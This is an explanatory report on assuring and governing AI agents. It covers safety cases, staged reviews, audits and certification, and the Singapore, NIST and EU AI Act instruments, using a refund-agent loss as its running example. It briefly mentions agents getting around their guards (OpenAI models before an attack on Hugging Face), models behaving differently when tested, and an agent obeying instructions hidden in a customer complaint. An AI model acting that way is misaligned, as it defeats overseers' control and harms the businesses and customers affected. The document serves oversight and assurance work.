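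The same principle can apply to a single action. Koch and Wellbrock propose a minimum bundle of evidence for any risky action that changes something outside the agent. The bundle contains much the same information as the shop's record of a large refund, plus a link to the full trajectory. The gateway could refuse to pay if anything other than the provider's receipt were missing, since the receipt exists only after payment. Koch and Wellbrock predict that complete bundles will make disputes cheaper to resolve, but they have not tested this.

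### Safety cases and staged reviews at OpenAI

OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases for its most capable models. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

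OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the statement, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

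During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff use a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Isolation then protects much less, so OpenAI relies more on the model behaving as intended (its alignment), along with automated checks and monitoring.

Evidence from one stage is not enough for the next, because a model that behaved well in isolation had no opportunity to, for example, leak a Slack message. Staged reviews address this problem, but passing them does not amount to having a safety case, which must also set out the argument in enough detail for someone else to find its defeaters, the reasons it might not hold.

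### Where confidence should rest

Bloomfield and Rushby would base confidence on the architecture around the model. They prefer an assurance case to take as little "credit" as possible for the good behaviour of its AI components. They welcome work that makes models more reliable, but say it does not amount to assurance unless it justifies a limit on how often failures occur. Engineers have long taken much the same approach to bought-in software of unknown quality in critical systems. The main advantage is that the case's conclusions still hold if the model turns out to behave badly. For example, the shop's hourly limit holds whether the model is careful, careless or manipulated by a dishonest customer.

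Others would base more of the case on evidence about how the model has been trained to tend to behave across many situations. A guard can block only what its designers know how to specify, and no simple guard would detect the dangerous sentence about the espresso machine. As agents take on more open-ended work, more of the possible harm will be hard to specify in this way. A very capable agent may also find a way around its guards, as OpenAI's models did before they attacked Hugging Face. An agent that doesn't tend to look for ways around its guards is safer even where the guards are weak. This helps explain why OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of models such as GPT-6 Astra.

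Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. The most autonomous agents on their scale can write and run their own code without human constraints. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Their position does not depend on predicting every failure. If neither the guards nor the training can be shown to work in unforeseen situations, it is reasonable to keep a person able to refuse.

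These positions differ partly over values, such as how much convenience is worth a given risk. But they also depend on facts that researchers can investigate:

- Can designers send every dangerous action through a check that is simple enough to verify? They can for refunds, but probably not for an agent that can run any command on a company's network.
- Does good behaviour in tests continue in real use? If models behave differently when they recognise a test, evidence about their dispositions is worth less.
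- Do people use the control they keep? Most of the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment did not, which is bad news for any case that relies on routine approval.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept a role for both architecture and trained behaviour, and the refund agent needs both. Assurance of its payments can rest almost entirely on the gateway, while assurance of its freely written emails depends more on the model and on monitoring. The agent has three narrow tools, so it is far from the full autonomy that Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli oppose. Their argument is strongest for an agent with broad access and the skill to get around its guards, because both of the other kinds of evidence are weakest for such an agent.

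### Criticisms of assurance cases

People trying to show that a system is safe may notice only the evidence that supports that conclusion. One example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After one caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that those preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also thinks that safety cases for AI have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

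Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks from the start of development until the system is retired. They accept that many safety cases for AI fall short of this. Too often, they say, developers write the case after building the system and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in testing.

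This is a good defence of the method, but it describes how people should use safety cases and doesn't show that a company in a hurry will use them that way. The shop could give one employee the job of defeating the case and record every defeater, including those it can't answer. It should also start this work before the agent goes live, while it can still change the design in response.

Another criticism is that a case can make guesses look precise. The shop's figure of $11,800 depends on there being only one burst and on a false note costing $300 a day. Confidence in the whole case also falls with each added sub-claim. If the shop is 95% sure of each of its four sub-claims, it may be only 80% sure that all four are true, and that doesn't account for defeaters nobody has thought of.

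The figures are still useful for comparing improvements. Cutting the length of a burst from four hours to two would save $2,000, while the weekly courier check saves $4,800. The check could still save more even if both numbers were off by a fair amount. The shop should present the $11,800 to its directors with the assumptions behind it, and show how the total changes if one of those assumptions is wrong.

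The last problem is that the people who write a case usually want it to succeed. The head of customer service wants to keep the agent, and an AI developer wants to release its model. Even if they are honest, they may judge a weak argument too kindly. Outside assessors can help if they see enough, and GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving them access like that of employees. OpenAI began trying this in November 2026 (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). A small shop is unlikely to get outside assessors of this kind, but it could ask its accountant to review the case and let the finance team, which has to explain the losses, decide whether each defeater has an adequate answer.

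## Standards, laws and audits that apply to agents

An accountant who reviews the shop's assurance case needs something to compare it with. Governments have published several documents since January 2026 that could be used for this, but the ones about agents are voluntary. The main binding law, the EU AI Act, takes effect in stages and was not designed around agents.

### Singapore's guide for deployers

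IMDA's framework for agentic AI addresses any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A shop that follows every recommendation can therefore still be held accountable if its agent issues a wrong refund.

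Singapore's framework for agentic AI has four parts. First, an organisation assesses the risks and limits them in advance by restricting the agent's tools, permissions and environment. Second, it makes particular people accountable and decides when a person must approve an action, especially if the action is high-stakes or irreversible. Third, it applies technical controls by testing the agent before release, rolling it out gradually and monitoring it afterwards. Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that, under the fourth part, users should know what the agent can do, which data it can reach and what they are responsible for.

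Singapore's IMDA revised its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 20 May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 organisations (Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*), but kept its four parts. The revision added case studies on automation bias, multi-agent systems and agents bought from other companies (Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)).

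The test for when to require approval is the most useful part for the refund agent, because the shop would have to explain why the agent can send emails, which can't be undone, without anyone's approval.

### NIST's work on agents

The US standards agency NIST started its agent programme in February 2026. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into security and identity. NIST contributes voluntary guidelines to the standards work.

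Its first substantial document on identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), consists mostly of questions. They include how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to make its logs tamper-proof, and how to tie its actions to a person's authorization. An especially hard question is what least privilege means for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. The shop can answer that for its refund agent, which has three tools, but a company whose agent does general office work may not be able to.

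The paper covers agents inside a company and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. It therefore applies to the shop's own agent but not to customers' shopping agents that file refund complaints, although the shop may soon have to deal with many of them.

The paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of them and an online resource hub (NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The project is still collecting comments and has not yet published the practice guide planned as its final product.

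NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* lists habits that companies should avoid, including giving an agent a person's password, issuing long-lived keys, granting broad access, and relying too heavily on human approval. The post calls the result of too many approval requests "consent fatigue". A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and defences against them, which is open for comment until 18 December.

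The closest thing to a US checklist is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. It sets out ten voluntary practices. US agencies have begun to write "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier documents had "AI", and the refund agent fits their definition of an "SI agent". The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks, but the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the isolated environments in which developers test models.

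Under the practices, before an incident an organisation limits the agent's access to what its task requires, sends its network traffic through a monitored gateway, builds ways to terminate it quickly, and runs drills. It also assumes that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the organisation's security. After an incident, it checks the containment before letting the agent resume, and notifies the government and anyone affected.

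The document also defines an "SI control incident", and a company needs a definition before it can count or report incidents. The agent must have taken significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. Unauthorized financial transactions can qualify. But if a customer hides an instruction in a complaint and the agent obeys it, the action counts as instructed, so the agencies would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction helps researchers who study what agents do unprompted, but it is a poor basis for the shop's loss records because the shop loses the money in both cases.

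### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU AI Act is legally binding. It covers companies outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU, according to the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An American shop with customers in France could therefore fall under it.

Its application dates changed this summer. European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 24 July as the publication date, with entry into force three days later. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, now looks like this:

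| Date | What applies | Effect on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first banned practices | The shop must support its staff's AI literacy, a duty the amendments softened |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act | Customers must be told that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III | Probably none |
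| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | None |

The amendments extended the deadline for some existing systems to label the content they generate. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that this extension does not cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

The EU AI Act's most important duties for agents apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

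Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must follow its instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, but not refunds for broken espresso machines. If the shop let the agent judge whether customers could afford to pay in instalments, that would probably count as credit scoring, and the high-risk duties would apply. A sub-agent that only looked for financial fraud would fall under an exception.

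### How agents fit the Act's categories

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system clearly covers agents, since it mentions "varying levels of autonomy" and outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments". It is less clear how the rest of the Act applies to them.

Much depends on a system's intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions and sales material. This works for the refund agent, but a general office agent might both summarise invoices and rank job applicants, and ranking applicants is a high-risk use. If a manager orders the ranking against the provider's instructions, Article 25 can make the manager's company the provider, with heavier duties. But if the manager only asks the agent to "sort out the hiring backlog" and the agent chooses to rank people, it is hard to say who changed the purpose.

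The Act's term "substantial modification" raises a similar problem. It means a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A new payment tool could easily qualify. It is uncertain whether a thousand saved notes would qualify if each is trivial but together they change how the agent treats one courier's parcels. A provider could avoid the question by stating in its assessment that memory will grow, but that would be a loophole unless it had also tested the effects of that growth.

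The shop's own role is also uncertain, because a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name counts as a provider. A shop that commissions an agent and gives it the shop's name may therefore be both provider and deployer, while a shop that subscribes to someone else's product is normally only a deployer.

Technical standards might settle some of this. A harmonised standard is one that the EU requested and then listed in its Official Journal. A high-risk system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

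### What the instruments have in common

The next table compares the documents that recommend or require particular measures. It leaves out the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which does neither.

| Property | Singapore's framework (voluntary) | NIST, NSA and CISA (voluntary) | EU AI Act, high-risk systems (binding from December 2027 or August 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Human approval at high-stakes or irreversible steps | Ways to block, contain or terminate activity quickly | A stop button or similar procedure that leads to a safe state |
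| Constraint | Limits on tools, permissions and surroundings | Least privilege, and a strict list of permitted network connections where possible | A general duty to reduce risks through design |
| Monitoring | Tests, gradual rollout and monitoring in use | Monitors for unexpected activity, and checks on the monitors | Automatic logs, and monitoring by the deployer |
| Accountability | Responsibilities assigned to people and suppliers | Retained evidence, and notice to government and affected parties | Trained overseers, and reports of serious incidents |

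The three agree surprisingly closely, given that they were written with different systems in mind. None of these provisions specifies how many seconds a stop may take, what share of harmful actions a monitor must catch, or how much money an agent may lose. ISO/IEC's controllability specification, which is also voluntary, provides tests for a stop but leaves the user to set the pass mark.

This is reasonable, because a stop that takes ten minutes to take effect is fine for an agent that drafts newsletters but useless for one that trades shares. However, it also means that two organisations can follow the same document and end up with very different protection.

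### How an audit of an agent differs from an audit of a model

Someone has to check whether a company has done what it claims. An outsider auditing a model mainly needs access to it, to send prompts, score the answers and report which version produced them. An audit of the refund agent needs much more than that, because most of what limits the agent's behaviour lies outside the model.

The auditor could begin by comparing the logs with the payment provider's records to see whether any refunds are missing from the logs. If 1% are missing, a random sample of 300 refunds has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample has to come from the provider's records, because a sample from the logs can't include refunds that the logs omit.

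The auditor next checks the agent's tools and permissions. They list every key the agent holds and try each one on a copy of the shop's systems, to see whether the agent can pay $210 without approval or open another customer's order. The shop's policy might forbid both while a forgotten key allows them, and prompting the model would not reveal that.

The auditor also has to watch the agent and its supervisors handle live cases, including on the busiest days. Watching live cases exposes customers' complaints and addresses to another company, so the shop has to limit what the auditor may copy.

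An audit result describes one configuration of an agent. The report should name the versions of the model, prompt, tools and permissions that the auditor examined, so readers can check whether the running agent still matches. If one of these changes every two weeks, a yearly audit matches the agent exactly for about two weeks of the year. Quarterly audits would raise that to about eight weeks.

The agent's memory changes with every saved note, so the auditor would have to approve a range of changes in advance, as the shop can for its own evidence, and specify which findings lapse when a change falls outside that range. For example, rewording an email template doesn't affect whether the payment gateway blocks a $210 refund, but adding a new payment tool does.

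### Certification and government plans for auditors

AIUC-1, a certification scheme for agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. It requires outside experts to test the agent, including its tool calls, at least every three months. This suits a changing system better than a yearly review of documents. ISO/IEC 42001, a more general standard, certifies how an organisation manages AI, so a company can hold that certificate without anyone having tested its agents.

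The company behind AIUC-1 works with insurers to cover losses from agents. An insurer that pays when a certified agent fails has a strong reason to want demanding tests, while a scheme operator that earns money from certificates has a reason to want many customers. Buyers should therefore ask who pays if the agent fails. They should also ask for the test results, because the certificate doesn't show how close the agent came to failing.

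AI auditors have no settled qualification. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) names this as an obstacle, along with auditors' poor access to information about the systems they assess. The government plans to build up the profession first, through a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on what information auditors need. It also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. The roadmap describes formal accreditation of assurance companies as premature while standards are immature. This order makes sense, because accrediting auditors who have no agreed method would mostly create false confidence. Until the profession exists, the shop has to judge an auditor's competence for itself.

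An earlier draft of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, would have required the largest AI developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030. Legislators removed that duty before the governor signed the bill in September 2025. The law still requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and say how far they used outside evaluators. Neither version would have required an audit of the refund agent, because the law concerns the developer of the shop's model.

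For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside assessor. This assessment is the process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements.

### What developers disclose

Because few audits are compulsory, buyers depend heavily on what developers choose to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines these disclosures by documenting 30 prominent agents from public information and correspondence with their developers.

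They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. They judged 13 of the agents to have the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of those had a published safety evaluation of the agent rather than the model.

A developer may run tests and keep the results private, so these counts measure disclosure, not safety. The index covers well-known products, and smaller suppliers might disclose more or less. It also describes agents as of about the end of 2025, and some developers have published more since. Even so, a shop that wants to buy an agent should expect to ask for test results in the contract, because the supplier probably hasn't published them.

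### Do agents need rules of their own?

Some specialists think agents mostly need existing rules to be applied properly. NIST argues in its blog post that shared passwords and excessive access are decades-old problems, and that solutions for agents will build on established practice. NIST has also been adapting its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI. THE Journal's *Proposed NIST Cybersecurity Guidelines Aim to Safeguard AI Systems* (2025) describes planned versions for single agents and for groups of agents. The EU's experience also supports this view, because legislators wrote detailed new duties before the standards existed and then had to postpone them.

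General frameworks also cover more than their critics say. Under any serious risk-management process, an organisation identifies what could go wrong, reduces the risk, and checks that the reduction works. A shop that did this thoroughly would anticipate a fault that makes every refund wrong, and so would limit the refunds paid each hour.

The opposing argument is that agents break an assumption behind the older rules. Access control limits what a program can reach, and for ordinary software this nearly determines what it will do. One reader of NIST's post replied that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Another pointed out that an agent can switch tools or delegate after the check, so the work can depart from what anyone intended even though every authorization is valid. Some of the commenters sell products for this problem, but the refund agent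 supports their argument, because the permission it needs to issue correct refunds also lets it issue wrong ones.

We can also test each instrument by asking whether the shop could have followed it and still lost $54,000 in the refund agent's four-hour burst of 900 wrong $60 refunds. The shop loses that much if it has no hourly limit.

| Instrument | What the shop could have had in place | Why the loss still happens |
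|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Few tools, approval above $200, monitoring, named managers | Each refund is too small to need approval |
| NIST's advice on identity | The agent's own identity, short-lived keys, narrow permissions | Every wrong refund is correctly authorized |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Least privilege, a stop that works, regular drills | The stop works, but the alarm comes late |
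| EU AI Act, duties in force now | Trained staff, customers who know they are dealing with AI | Neither duty limits payments |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties followed voluntarily | Logs, a trained overseer, a stop button | The log records 900 wrong refunds |
| AIUC-1 | A valid certificate and recent tests | The fault arrives with an update after the last test |

It is hard to judge before a loss whether a business has applied a general framework fully. This shop already had a risk register, a responsible manager and a monitoring plan before its loss, and an auditor might well have approved all three. Defenders of general frameworks could fairly answer that the shop did not apply them fully, because it missed an obvious risk. But if every large loss counts afterwards as proof of incomplete application, the claim that the frameworks suffice can never be proved wrong.

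Rules written for agents would not necessarily do better. A law could require an hourly limit on payments, and a limit of $1,000 would have cut the loss to $4,000. But a shop could satisfy the same law with a limit of $100,000, and no single figure would suit both a kitchen shop and an airline. The limit also would not stop the false note about a courier or the email that calls a cracked espresso machine safe.

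The more useful rule for agents would let the operator set the loss limit and make that limit testable. The shop would have to state the largest monthly loss it accepts from the agent, name the mechanism that enforces this limit, and list the changes that require retesting it. Existing frameworks already permit all of this, and the rule would make it mandatory. An auditor could then submit a burst of fake refunds on a copy of the shop's systems and check whether the payments stop at $1,000.
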